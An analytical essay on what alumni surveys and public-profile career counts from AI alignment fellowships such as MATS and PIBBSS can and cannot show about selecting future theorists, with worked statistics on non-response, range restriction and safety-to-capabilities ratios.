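# What alumni outcomes from alignment fellowships show about selecting theorists

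## What alignment fellowships are and what their alumni could teach about selection

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In an alignment fellowship, newcomers do this research under a mentor for a few months, usually with a stipend. These programs publish figures on where their former fellows work. The figures serve mainly as a track record, but some readers also treat them as evidence about whom a program should admit. This second use is hardest to assess for fellows who become theorists, people who try to advance alignment mainly by argument, definition and proof.

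### MATS and PIBBSS

Much of the evidence comes from two programs. MATS started in late 2021 as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, but Theory is still one of the program's seven tracks. Fellows ("scholars" in older documents) work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, most of them in Berkeley and the rest in London. Each belongs to a stream, a group working with one mentor or team of mentors, and meets the mentor for at least an hour a week. Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, roughly 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got one.

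The cohorts have grown. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and the plan for summer 2026 was 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS then added an autumn round, moving to three cohorts a year, and says it has supported over 500 researchers since it began. Places are still scarce. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of application data from five cohorts, reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 got offers, roughly one in eighteen.

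For the winter 2027 round, MATS asked every applicant to provide their background, short written answers and two referees, and to take a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the Empirical track who passed that stage took standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill. Applicants to Theory and the other tracks skipped these assessments and applied directly to mentors, who set their own questions, interviews and work tests.

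PIBBSS is smaller and recruits from other disciplines. The name stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but keeps the old name for its fellowship. The program lasts about three months and pairs neuroscientists, biologists, philosophers, mathematicians and others with alignment researchers. PIBBSS lists John Wentworth and Abram Demski, both known for theory, among its past mentors. It began in 2022 with 20 fellows and 14 mentors, and still plans for about 20 fellows in its winter 2026–27 round in Cape Town. The call for that round is aimed at PhD and postdoctoral researchers, or people with comparable experience, and PIBBSS reports over 73 alumni there. Applicants send a CV and a personal statement, then work out a project and find a mentor through interviews.

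### Why three months is short for judging a theorist

PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2024 round describes a project of each kind from that year's cohort. Magdalena Wache worked on factored space models, a mathematical framework for causality between levels of abstraction. The framework is meant to handle cases where some variables fully determine another, as the motions of molecules determine the temperature of a gas. Standard causal diagrams handle these cases poorly. Readers can check work like hers by examining the definitions and following the proofs. Matthew Clarke studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to split a language model's internal activity into separate "features". If the features were independent, any two would appear together only as often as chance predicts. Clarke instead found heavy-tailed co-occurrence, with some combinations appearing far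 more often than others. Readers can check this result by running the models again.

Wache's project is conceptual research, or theory, and Clarke's is empirical research. Some projects are harder to classify. The Alignment Research Center, which hosts a MATS stream, wants fellows with a strong mathematics background to help build a theoretically grounded account of how neural networks produce their behaviour, work that could count as either.

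Experiments tend to produce results that a mentor can rank at the end of a summer. One mentor in the 2024 round called a fellow's output "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks). That ranking presupposes many similar papers, and theoretical work has fewer to compare against. In the 2023 cohort of 18 fellows and 11 mentors, Martín Soto looked for an algorithm that would satisfy the demands of updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. *Retrospective* (Nora and Dusan, 2024) reports that he ended with an algorithm that had many of the desired properties but lacked some important ones, along with results on which properties conflict. Whether this is the first work of an important theorist or a competent study of an approach that leads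 nowhere depends a good deal on what other people build on it, which nobody knows when the summer ends.

Mentors still make forecasts about fellows. Nora and Dusan, who organised the 2023 round, quote a longstanding alignment researcher who gave one fellow a 20% chance to "clearly surpass everyone else in AI alignment before we all die". Even the eventual outcome couldn't show whether that forecast was right, because a 20% chance is compatible with either result. Checking a mentor's accuracy would take a few dozen forecasts from that mentor and years to see how they came out.

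In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, discussed training for "Connectors", MATS's word for people who bridge exploratory theory and empirical science and sometimes start new lines of research. He thought their ideal training would last 12 to 24 months, compared with MATS's 10 weeks plus what was then a four-month extension. He added that MATS chose people to fit the preferences of established mentors rather than for the originality of their own research ideas, so most of its scholars were "Iterators", who extend an existing line of work. MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* describes Iterators as comparatively easy to identify and develop. Connectors are not quite the same as theorists, but there is no obvious reason a pure theorist would show their quality any sooner. Although Kidd runs one of the main programs that select for speculative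 basic research, he admitted that he did not really know how to evaluate it and would rather defer to experts.

### Program effect and selection

According to MATS, 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. We take this figure at face value for now and leave aside how alumni surveys arrive at such figures. People would like to learn two things from it.

One is the program effect: did the fellowship change careers? Let Y be 1 if a person ends up in the work of interest and 0 otherwise. Every fellow has two such values, Y(with program) and Y(without program), and the effect is the average of

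Y(with program) − Y(without program)

over the fellows. The 75% is the average of the first term, with "works in the field" as the outcome. The second term is a counterfactual, what would have happened to the same people had they stayed away, and no count of alumni contains it. If 70% of them would have found such work anyway, MATS changed the careers of 5 in 100. If 20% would have, it changed 55 in 100. There is some reason to fear the first case, because people who win one place in eighteen were capable and motivated before they arrived. Settling it takes a comparison group, similar people who did not take part.

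The other is selection, meaning whom the program should admit. This depends on P(becomes a productive theorist) and how it varies with a predictor X, something the program knows about an applicant at admission, such as a degree, a test score or a publication. A placement rate averages over all values of X, so it hides this variation. Suppose a third of alumni hold some particular degree. An overall rate of 75% could mean that degree-holders and the rest both place at 75%, that degree-holders place at 95% and the rest at 65%, or that degree-holders place at 55% and the rest at 85%. The overall rate therefore doesn't show whether the degree predicts better placement, worse placement or neither. The 75% also covers the whole field, so it would be the same whether a third of those alumni did theory or none did.

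Even if a fellowship changed nobody's career, its alumni's doctorates could still predict very well who became a theorist, because the same people would have become theorists without it. An admissions committee that cares about its own impact needs to know how the program's effect varies with applicants' characteristics, which is harder to learn than either the overall effect or who is likely to succeed. Suppose one applicant has a 60% chance of becoming a theorist with the program and 55% without it, while another has a 30% chance with it and 5% without. The first is more likely to succeed, but the program raises the second's chances by 25 percentage points, five times as much as the first's. Most discussion of "selecting for talent" overlooks this difference. Data on alumni alone cannot show who gains most from a program, so the rest of the argument covers only the more modest task of predicting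 who becomes a theorist.

### What evidence about selection needs

Even for prediction, a dataset has to meet five requirements.

1. Someone recorded the predictors before entry. An analyst who collects them years later from public profiles will find fuller profiles for the people who succeeded, and will count publications that came out of the program itself. MATS has application records, but the standardised work tests in them belong to the Empirical track.
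2. The outcome identifies conceptual work. "Works in AI safety" puts a person who proves theorems about idealised agents together with one who builds cybersecurity benchmarks, and MATS trains both.
3. The people observed differ on the predictor. If every fellow in the theory streams has a strong mathematics background, their careers contain no information about what happens to people without one.
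4. There are enough people. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between a 10% and a 20% rate of becoming a theorist, at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst needs about 200 people in each group. All the alumni of PIBBSS together would not fill half of one group.
5. Enough time has passed. If theorists take years to develop, a count at six months mostly registers who found a next job quickly. After its first round PIBBSS thought it "largely too early to tell" whether fellows from distant disciplines would stay with alignment.

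Learning about selection from alumni outcomes requires both good records and enough elapsed time, but at MATS the fellows with the most uniform records have had the least time to develop their careers. MATS first reviewed applications centrally for the summer 2026 cohort, after partly centralising the review for the previous cohort. Before that, each stream reviewed its own applicants.

Variation is the easiest requirement to overlook, because selection can remove it in a way that misleads. Demski's stream at MATS works on agent foundations, the study of what trust, goals and decisions amount to for an idealised agent. Its description on the summer 2026 page gives an unusually explicit rule that an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. Suppose a mentor could score both skills from 1 to 10 and admitted everyone whose product reached 40. An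 applicant with 10 in mathematics and 4 in philosophy would get in, as would one with 5 in mathematics and 8 in philosophy, and both would have a fit of 40. Among fellows near the line, mathematical skill therefore doesn't predict fit, although the rule that admitted them depends on it. An analyst who saw only those fellows might wrongly advise the mentor to stop asking about mathematics. The simpler and better-known form of this problem is range restriction, where a correlation weakens because one observes only people who scored high on the predictor. *MATS fellow selection* reports a severe case of it in one of its comparisons.

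### An invented cohort

In an invented example, a program follows 60 former fellows for five years. Of the 20 who entered with a mathematics doctorate, 6 (30%) became theorists, compared with 2 (5%) of the 40 who entered without one.

The gap is probably not due to chance. If the doctorate made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 1.3% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The size of the gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 47 percentage points. The result also depends on a few judgements about who counts as a theorist. If two of the six were reclassified as empirical researchers, the 1.3% would rise to about 9%.

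With those reservations, the program could fairly expect future fellows with mathematics doctorates to become theorists more often than other fellows, provided it chooses fellows in the same way and places them in the same streams. This could help it plan, for instance, how many theory mentors to recruit. It would not justify requiring the doctorate for entry, because 14 of the 20 fellows who had one did something else, and the requirement would have excluded two of the eight theorists.

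Nor does it follow that a theory mentor should prefer the doctorate when choosing between two applicants. Suppose the same 60 people divided among streams like this, with each cell giving the number who became theorists:

| | Mathematics doctorate | No mathematics doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Theory streams | 6 of 15 | 2 of 5 |
| Empirical streams | 0 of 5 | 0 of 35 |
| All fellows | 6 of 20 | 2 of 40 |

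Within the theory streams the rate is 40% in both columns. The doctorate made people more likely to land in a theory stream and, once they were there, told their mentors nothing further. The bottom row is the same as before, and it is all that most published alumni figures could supply even in principle. (Five people without doctorates is of course far too few to establish that the two rates are equal, which is the numbers problem again.)

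The program effect stays unknown throughout. All eight might have become theorists without the fellowship, or none.

The careers of the 60 fellows don't show how the people the program turned down would have done. At a rate of 30%, a cohort of 60 mathematics doctorates would contain 18 theorists, compared with the actual eight. But the 20 doctorates admitted were the ones mentors liked best among those who applied, and the other 40 would have to come from people who were rejected or never applied. Their rate could be well below 30%, or higher if the mentors were poor judges of promise.

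## Surveys of MATS alumni

To fill in a table like the one for the invented cohort, a program has to find its former fellows and ask what they do now. MATS has surveyed its alumni at least twice. It published the results of a 2024 survey itself, and *MATS fellow selection*, the unsigned analysis from May 2026, reports the results of a 2025 survey.

### The 2024 survey

MATS published the results of its 2024 alumni survey that autumn. The survey covered its first four programs, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people, 46% of the alumni of those programs, replied in early to mid 2024. MATS was much smaller during those programs than it is now.

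When asked about their current work, 49% of the 72 respondents chose "Working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29% chose "Conducting alignment research independently", for a total of 78%, or 56 people. Control means keeping AI systems in check even if their aims turn out to be wrong. One person (1.4%) chose "Working/interning on AI capabilities", which means making AI systems more powerful.

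These categories are broad. An intern counts the same as someone with a permanent job, and some of the descriptions that MATS quotes are hard to classify. One alumnus was working on a project at AI Safety Camp, another training program, and had just finished an introductory fellowship elsewhere. A second had a postdoc on an unrelated topic and thought about alignment in their spare time.

Since MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. During or after the program, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's informal writing. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for another 40%, and a PhD for 20%.

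Degrees are the closest thing to a predictor in the published results, but MATS didn't break down alumni's current work by degree. Such a breakdown would have included only about 14 people with PhDs (20% of 72), some of whom may have finished the degree after the fellowship, too late for an admissions committee to have seen it.

The published results originally put the share of surveyed alumni working on capabilities at 7%, or five people. MATS then found that two of the five had not finished the program before winter 2023–24, the cutoff for the survey. Two of the remaining three had first answered in September 2024, after the period the statistics covered, which left one person in 72. MATS still lists all three eligible people, and notes that adding the two late ones would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%. It correctly argues that this would mislead, because other alumni also answered late and adding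 back only the ones who worked on capabilities would inflate the share. But a figure that falls from 7% to 1.4% when four people are excluded can't support a strong conclusion, and MATS had given a different figure, 3.7%, in comments on its winter 2023–24 retrospective. Respondents could also tick more than one category. According to MATS, people on safety teams at the large AI companies generally ticked alignment, and some of them also ticked capabilities.

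### The 84 alumni who did not answer

If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 156 alumni and about 84 of them did not reply. Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from people who don't. Its possible size is easy to work out. Let q be the share of the 84 who worked on alignment. The share among all alumni is then

0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × q.

If none of the 84 alumni who didn't respond worked on alignment, the true share was 56 of 156, or 36%. If all of them did, it was 140 of 156, or 90%. The width of this range, 54 percentage points, equals the non-response rate, so the answers of the 72 who responded can't narrow it.

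Ordinary sampling error, which is all the usual margin of error covers, is small by comparison. If the 72 had been a random draw from the 156, the 95% interval around 78% would run from about 71% to 85%.

The low end of the range is less believable than the high end. Fewer than half of all alumni would be working on alignment only if fewer than 22 of the 84 non-respondents, about a quarter, were doing so. That seems low for people who had won a competitive place and spent months on the subject. If the non-respondents were half as likely as the respondents to work on alignment, the overall share would be 57%. It is therefore fairly safe to believe that most early alumni were still in the field in 2024, but choosing a figure between 55% and 80% requires a guess about the non-respondents.

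The guess should probably be on the low side. Someone who has left alignment has less reason to fill in a form from an alignment program, although a researcher with a deadline may ignore it too. One respondent called the experience slightly negative and said it had left them feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community. It isn't known how many others felt this way and didn't respond.

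MATS acknowledged in a smaller follow-up of its fifth cohort that respondents "may not fully represent the entire alumni population". It added that the findings agreed with its team's observations and informal conversations with alumni. This is a weak check, because staff talk most with alumni who stay in touch, who are also the most likely to answer surveys.

Looking up each alumnus is a better way to fill gaps in the survey data. When a reader asked how many alumni worked at the large AI companies, MATS replied that the survey's job data were incomplete, but that the information was usually public and it was researching each alumnus separately.

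Non-response causes a different problem for selection. Admissions staff need to know whether the share of theorists differs between, say, people with and without doctorates. A survey can get this comparison roughly right even if it gets the overall share badly wrong. Suppose theorists are four times as likely to answer as everyone else, whatever their degrees. The survey then overstates the share of theorists in both groups, but the odds of being a theorist among respondents rise by the same factor of four in each, so the ratio between the two groups' odds doesn't change.

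The comparison fails when the likelihood of replying depends on the combination of career and degree. For example, if 50 alumni have doctorates and 50 don't, and 10 in each group are theorists, then having a doctorate doesn't predict being a theorist. In this example, 8 of the 10 theorists in each group reply. Most of the 40 non-theorists with doctorates have gone back to university posts and lost touch, and only 8 of the 40 reply, compared with 20 of the 40 non-theorists without doctorates.

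| | Doctorate | No doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Theorists among all alumni | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Theorists among those who reply | 8 of 16 (50%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |

The survey would show a large but false advantage for alumni with doctorates. Its overall response rate would be 44%, close to what MATS achieved, and no one could detect the error from the replies.

### What alumni thought would have happened otherwise

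MATS also asked alumni what they would have done without the program. These self-reported counterfactuals are the only evidence about the program effect in either survey. The headline is that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. (It is a coincidence that this matches the 78% working on alignment.)

The figure can't refer to all 72 people, because only 68% had published anything. If it refers to those 49, then 38 of them said that their work would "possibly" or "probably" not have appeared without MATS, but MATS combined the two answers. Someone who thinks there was a 20% chance that the work would never have appeared can honestly tick "possibly". If everyone who ticked "possibly" meant 20%, and everyone who ticked "probably" meant 70%, the expected number of people whose work depended on MATS would be between 8 and 27, depending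 on how the 38 split. Those percentages are invented, but any reasonable choice gives a wide range. The other answers were more modest: 10% said that MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, 14% by one to six months, and 8% that it had made the quality "much higher".

The question about "their publication" is also ambiguous. It could refer to a particular paper or to publishing at all, and a program's effect on a career depends on the second. A paper on a topic the mentor suggested would almost certainly not exist if its author had spent the summer elsewhere, but the author might still have written a different one.

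People can misjudge even simpler things about themselves. In the summer 2023 program, MATS asked fellows at the start and end how many people in the field they would feel comfortable asking for advice. One fellow's answer fell from 30 to 20 despite two months of networking events. MATS attributed this to variation in how people judge such numbers, which is surely right. The alumni survey's question was harder because it asked people to judge how their lives would have gone otherwise, rather than their present situation, in some cases two years after that alternative would have begun.

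One reply about organising two conferences on alignment and singular learning theory (a mathematical theory of how learning systems generalise) shows how hard the answers are to use. The respondent ticked that "probably no version of this" would have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped it up by less than six months, and that MATS had sped it up by more than six months. Perhaps the answers differed for the two conferences, but the form had no way to record that.

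Some claims about single events deserve more weight. One alumnus wrote that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has said nearly the same under his own name in MATS's call for summer 2026. A founder knows how the founding team met and what other options it had. But Hobbhahn's statement is still one person's judgement, and MATS chose it for an advertisement.

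Questions about plans may be more reliable than questions about results, because fellows with a real offer from elsewhere often know what they would have done. The summer 2023 fellows mostly expected that, without MATS, they would have worked at a technology company, studied alone or done research alone. Thirteen thought they would probably have done mentored research somewhere else. MATS also asked how useful the alternative would have been, and 17 of the 60 fellows answered. Nine said "somewhat less" useful and eight said "much less". These fellows had turned the alternative down and chosen to answer an optional question about it, which may have biased their answers towards MATS.

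The plan to do research alone is the most relevant one for theorists. They work with pen and paper and need no computing budget, so they could more easily have carried on without a program than people who train models. One alumnus in the 2024 survey said that without MATS they would probably have spent more time learning to code, but would likely have done some agent foundations work later as well. If theorists could often have carried on alone, the program's effect on them might be smaller than on other fellows, or it might consist mainly of better feedback. MATS could look into this by publishing counterfactual plans by stream, which it hasn't done.

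### The 2025 survey

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni again and received 123 replies from people in cohorts 1.0 to 8.1. MATS counted 446 fellows a few months later, which puts the response rate at roughly 28%. Because the other 72% did not reply, the share of all alumni with any given outcome could lie anywhere in a range about 72 percentage points wide, even wider than in 2024.

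*MATS fellow selection*, the published analysis of these replies, is of doubtful standing. It has no named author, only the line "Generated 2026-05-10", and it is hosted on a general hosting service rather than MATS's own site. Its introduction lists MATS's application records, mentor evaluations and alumni survey as its data, and its recommendations are for whoever designs the autumn 2026 admissions. MATS does not appear to have published or acknowledged it.

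The analysis gives the same cohort size for summer 2026 as MATS announced, though anyone could have copied that figure. Other details suggest haste. One page describes the summer 2026 cohort as having already run and another as having just started, but on 10 May it was still some weeks away. A technical note ends with "Saved to project memory", so an AI coding assistant likely produced at least some of the text. This is probably a real analysis of real data that nobody checked line by line, so each figure needs testing separately.

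The analysis covers 106 of the 123 respondents, those whose latest cohort was 4.0 (summer 2023) or later. It gives percentages for each main program and each extension. Converted to headcounts and grouped, they come to this:

| Cohorts | Replies | Published since MATS | Paper at a top conference | Received funding | At an AI safety organisation | At a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 5.1 | 20 | 17 | 10 | 18 | 18 | 15 |
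| 6.0 and 6.1 | 23 | 17 | 10 | 15 | 23 | 18 |
| 7.0 and 7.1 | 30 | 22 | 9 | 9 | 28 | 22 |
| 8.0 and 8.1 | 33 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 32 | 31 |
| All | 106 | 68 | 35 | 49 | 101 | 86 |

The publication figures look sensible, since the newest cohorts had hardly had time to publish. In the oldest cohorts, 85% of alumni had published, compared with 36% in the newest. Rates of funding and conference papers also fall from the oldest cohorts to the newest.

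The last two columns, however, put 95% of respondents at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, so at least 81 of the 106 must be in both. Some overlap is natural, since someone on Anthropic's alignment team could count as both. But the accompanying text gives the share at safety non-profits or companies as "50–80%+" across cohorts, while no cohort in the table is below 83%.

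The timing of the survey makes the frontier-lab column even harder to believe. Cohort 8.0 was the summer 2025 program, so its members answered during the fellowship or within weeks of its end, and those in 8.1 were at most starting their extension. Yet the column puts 31 of these 33 people at frontier labs, the highest share of any group. Very few of them can have had jobs there, though some may have given their mentor's employer as their own.

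Earlier evidence points the same way. In December 2024, MATS followed up with fellows from its 5.1 extension. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. In the 2025 table, every respondent from that extension is at a frontier lab. These findings don't flatly contradict each other, because there are only a handful of respondents and several months had passed. MATS also told applicants for its ninth cohort that "200+" of its pre-2025 alumni worked at the labs, government bodies and non-profits combined. If 81% of all 450 or so alumni were at frontier labs, the labs alone would have more than 360.

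A coding error would explain the pattern, for instance if the software counted any entry in an employment field as a yes. An earlier bug in the same project would have left several columns empty without warning if it had not been caught. Whatever the cause, the two employer columns are best left out of any argument about where alumni go.

According to the analysis, the survey should be read as an upper bound on MATS's impact, because engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to reply. But both publication and funding could end up higher than the table shows, because a blank answer about funding counts as no funding and a third of the respondents had barely finished the program.

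Respondents also named the ways in which MATS had helped them:

| What alumni credited | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Greater research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

This list puts skill first, but the text below it ranks connections and résumé ahead of skill, and *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, another part of the same analysis, repeats that claim. Résumé, connections and references together do outnumber skill, 75 mentions to 32, but that compares three categories with one. In the 2024 survey, alumni who had gone through hiring rounds also named skill more often than credentials, 49% to 38%.

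That so many people credited the résumé and the reference matters more than the order. If employers hire partly because of MATS's name, then a placement partly measures MATS's reputation, and an admissions committee that treats placements as proof of ability will mistake some of the effects of its own past decisions for evidence of ability.

### Where the theorists are

The published results from 2024 and 2025 don't separate theorists from other alumni. The 2024 survey's answer options covered the terms on which people worked and whether their work served alignment or capabilities. The 2025 analysis groups people by publications, funding and type of employer.

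The 29% who were "conducting alignment research independently" are a poor substitute for a count of theorists, as the fifth cohort shows, even though people often picture a theorist as someone working alone on a grant. About five months after that cohort's extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 fellows, six of whom were doing independent research. Several respondents were between jobs or doing independent research while they looked for permanent positions. Almost all the fellows had originally hoped to join an existing organisation, and most of those who had considered working independently worried about how stable it would be.

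MATS described that cohort as the most dominated by empirical research up to then, with 44% of the research on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations of model behaviour, and 17% on oversight and control. Fellows in the extension may have differed somewhat from the whole cohort, but it would be surprising if most of the six were doing theory. The label "independent" referred to who paid them, if anyone did.

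The cohorts in the 2024 survey leaned the same way, at least by summer 2023, when about a third of final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. At the time, MATS described itself as primarily a program for "prosaic" alignment, which means aligning systems built with current methods. It supported more speculative agendas, including agent foundations, mainly for what they might reveal. The 21 independent researchers in the survey therefore probably included some theorists as well as experimentalists between jobs, but nobody outside MATS can determine the proportions.

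The substitute also misses theorists who have jobs. One respondent worked with the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for theory, and would naturally have ticked the box for working on alignment. Other theorists may have been doctoral students.

MATS could fix this fairly easily by recording each respondent's stream and asking what kind of research they do now. The analysis that produced the 2025 figures already matched respondents to their cohorts in the application data. Matching them to the tracks they had applied for would help less than it seems, because applicants could select several. For the summer 2026 round, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, from the same analysis, reports that 687 applicants selected the Theory track and 36 of them received offers. But 107 of the 126 people with offers had selected Empirical, so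 at least 17 of the 36 had selected both, and their offers may well have come from empirical streams.

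## Career counts from public profiles

Analysts can also look alumni up without waiting for them to reply. They take a list of everyone who went through a program, find each person's LinkedIn profile or website, note the current job and sort the jobs into categories. Universities do this routinely. Claremont McKenna College's web page *Outcomes* reports that the college matched over 6,000 alumni to public LinkedIn profiles and checked them against its student database. *Career Outcomes*, from Brown's Data Science Institute, describes reviewing every master's graduate's profile once a year, usually in August, and presents the resulting employment rates as estimates.

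Public profiles may cover alumni who would never answer a survey. They also list past jobs with dates, so an analyst can see where someone worked one year or three years after the program, while a survey records only their situation on the day they answer. But profiles can be out of date. At Brown, a graduate who changed jobs in September could remain listed in the old one until the following August. A bigger problem is that the analyst, rather than the alumni, has to decide from a job title whether someone works on AI safety, and two careful people can decide differently.

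### Clay's count of nine fellowships

Christopher Clay analysed the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, 218 of them from MATS and 31 from PIBBSS. His main table shows how many had done another fellowship as well. The table below gives the figures for all nine together and for three of them, including ERA, whose fellows often go on to other programs:

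| | All nine | MATS | ERA | PIBBSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 647 | 218 | 84 | 31 |
| Did another fellowship | 139 (21.5%) | 45 (20.6%) | 25 (29.8%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Before this one | 80 (12.4%) | 33 (15.1%) | 8 (9.5%) | 5 (16.1%) |
| After this one | 72 (11.1%) | 15 (6.9%) | 17 (20.2%) | 3 (9.7%) |

Thirteen people did another fellowship both before and after, so the last two rows of the first column add up to more than 139.

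Clay was surprised that 11.1% of the 647 fellows did another fellowship, because none of the nine programs is designed to be much more senior than the others. The share will probably rise, since some fellows were still in their programs. ERA fellows were about three times as likely as MATS fellows to do another one, which fits MATS's reputation as a program people reach late. Only three PIBBSS fellows did another one, and the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

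In a career count, a second fellowship can look like a placement. Someone who goes from ERA to MATS is counted as "working in AI safety", even though their stipend may run out in three months. Taking a second fellowship isn't necessarily a bad sign, since some people need six months of training rather than three, and the 12 to 24 months that Kidd thought ideal for Connectors would take several fellowships.

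An earlier fellowship may also predict later outcomes, and profile dates show that it came before entry. Clay's table doesn't show whether the 33 MATS fellows with an earlier fellowship did better afterwards than the other 185, but the full dataset, which he shares on request, might.

Looking people up avoids the problem of non-response only if the analyst finds everyone. Clay found 218 of the 446 fellows MATS had counted by the end of 2025, or 49%, which is only slightly more than the 46% who answered the 2024 survey. He also found 31 PIBBSS alumni. The 2022 and 2023 rounds alone had 38 fellows, and PIBBSS now reports over 73 alumni, but some of them may have joined after Clay collected his data. He therefore found between 42% and 82% of the PIBBSS alumni he could have found.

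Another sign of gaps in his table is that he counted nine direct moves between GovAI, a governance program, and the fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), but only four of the 12 IAPS fellows in the table had done any other fellowship. Some people must have had IAPS on their profiles but been missing from his list of IAPS fellows.

### What counts as working in AI safety

Clay also estimated how many alumni had stayed in AI safety. He extracted the data partly with AI tools, then judged for himself who worked in the field. When a reader was surprised by how high the share was, Clay replied that he had no formal definition and "was eyeballing it a bit". He asked readers to treat the results as a rough guide, and pointed out that MATS had found a similar share among its own alumni.

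This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because MATS has used its own figure to mean several things. In its call for the ninth cohort, in autumn 2025, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. The call for summer 2026 dropped the cut-off date and gave the figure as "about 80% of alumni". Then in January 2026, in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said that 80% of the 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety and about 98% were employed in some capacity. MATS now puts 75% of its pre-2026 alumni in "AI alignment, transparency and security".

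Kidd's version, in which 80% of 446 alumni had permanent jobs in AI safety, can't be quite right. Of the 98 fellows from summer 2025, 75 had gone on to a six-month extension that would still have been running in January. To reach 80%, or 357 people, 96% of the other 371 alumni would have needed permanent jobs in the field. He most likely combined the percentage for the earlier alumni with the headcount for all of them. He also said that the 80% included independent researchers living on grants, and few people would call that a permanent job.

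The share of alumni counted as working in AI safety depends heavily on the definition. In a follow-up of its fifth cohort about five months after the extension, MATS found that 61% of 18 respondents were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. The share is therefore 61% if only full-time work counts, or 83% if any safety-related work does.

The definition matters just as much for alumni at frontier labs. By Clay's count, 4.5% of alumni, or around 30 people, work there outside the safety teams. He left out only those who were explicitly on a safety team, so he probably counted anyone with a vague job title as outside. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by a grantmaker at the funder Coefficient Giving, lists Gabriel Wu as a "member of technical staff (alignment)" at OpenAI. Without the word in brackets, a stranger couldn't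 tell that he works on safety. Labs also employ people in policy, security and operations, who are neither on a safety team nor making models more powerful. The 4.5% therefore probably overestimates the share doing capabilities work at the labs, although it leaves out capabilities work elsewhere.

### Eight to one, or 56 to one

In the comments on the same post, one reader worried that training programs also send people into capabilities work. Someone replied that "the longitudinal MATS career data" showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. The person replying presumably works at MATS, since they write "our alumni", and is probably Kidd, since the comment follows a summary of his earlier writing on this worry and begins by revising an estimate.

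If 80% of alumni work in safety, a safety-to-capabilities ratio of 8:1 means about 10% work in capabilities, or around 45 of the 446. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% worked on alignment and 1.4% on capabilities, a ratio of about 56:1.

The 56:1 ratio is fragile because it has only one person on one side. If we treat the survey as a random sample, the 95% interval reaches down to about 10:1. Before MATS corrected its data, the survey had five people in capabilities, which would make the ratio about 11:1. Counting all three eligible people instead of one would make it about 19:1. The 8:1 ratio refers to people who are "employed", and leaving out the 21 survey respondents who did alignment research independently lowers 56:1 to 35:1.

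Non-response could explain the rest only if the alumni who didn't reply differed greatly from those who did. If the 84 non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, about 33 of them did. Non-respondents were probably also more likely to work on capabilities, but for all 156 early alumni to have an 8:1 ratio of alignment to capabilities work, about ten of the 84 would have had to be in capabilities. That is 12%, more than eight times the 1.4% rate among respondents.

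The survey also covered only the first four programs, while the 2026 data presumably cover later ones too. If the early alumni had stayed at 56:1, the later cohorts would need a ratio of about 5:1 to match the 2026 data, with roughly 15% of them in capabilities. Some increase is believable because more of the later fellows trained for the kind of work labs hire for, but a tenfold increase is harder to believe.

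A few career moves after 2024 would be enough to sharply lower the ratio of people working in safety to people working in capabilities. If five of the 57 people had moved from safety to capabilities by 2026, the ratio would have fallen from 56:1 to 51:6, or 8.5:1. All five could have come from the 21 independent researchers, many of whom were probably looking for jobs.

Reclassifying five people would change the counts as much as five career moves would. In the survey, alumni classified themselves, whereas someone at MATS may have classified them for the 2026 figure. MATS's published descriptions of the three alumni in capabilities show how much the two methods could differ. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, which almost anyone would call capabilities work. The description of another mentioned "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which many analysts would have put under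 safety.

Kidd doesn't think safety work can be cleanly separated from capabilities work. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work", and discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Researchers intended it to make models easier to steer, and it also made them useful enough to sell. Even if he is right about the research, a career count has to separate the two, so the 8:1 ratio depends on where MATS drew the line.

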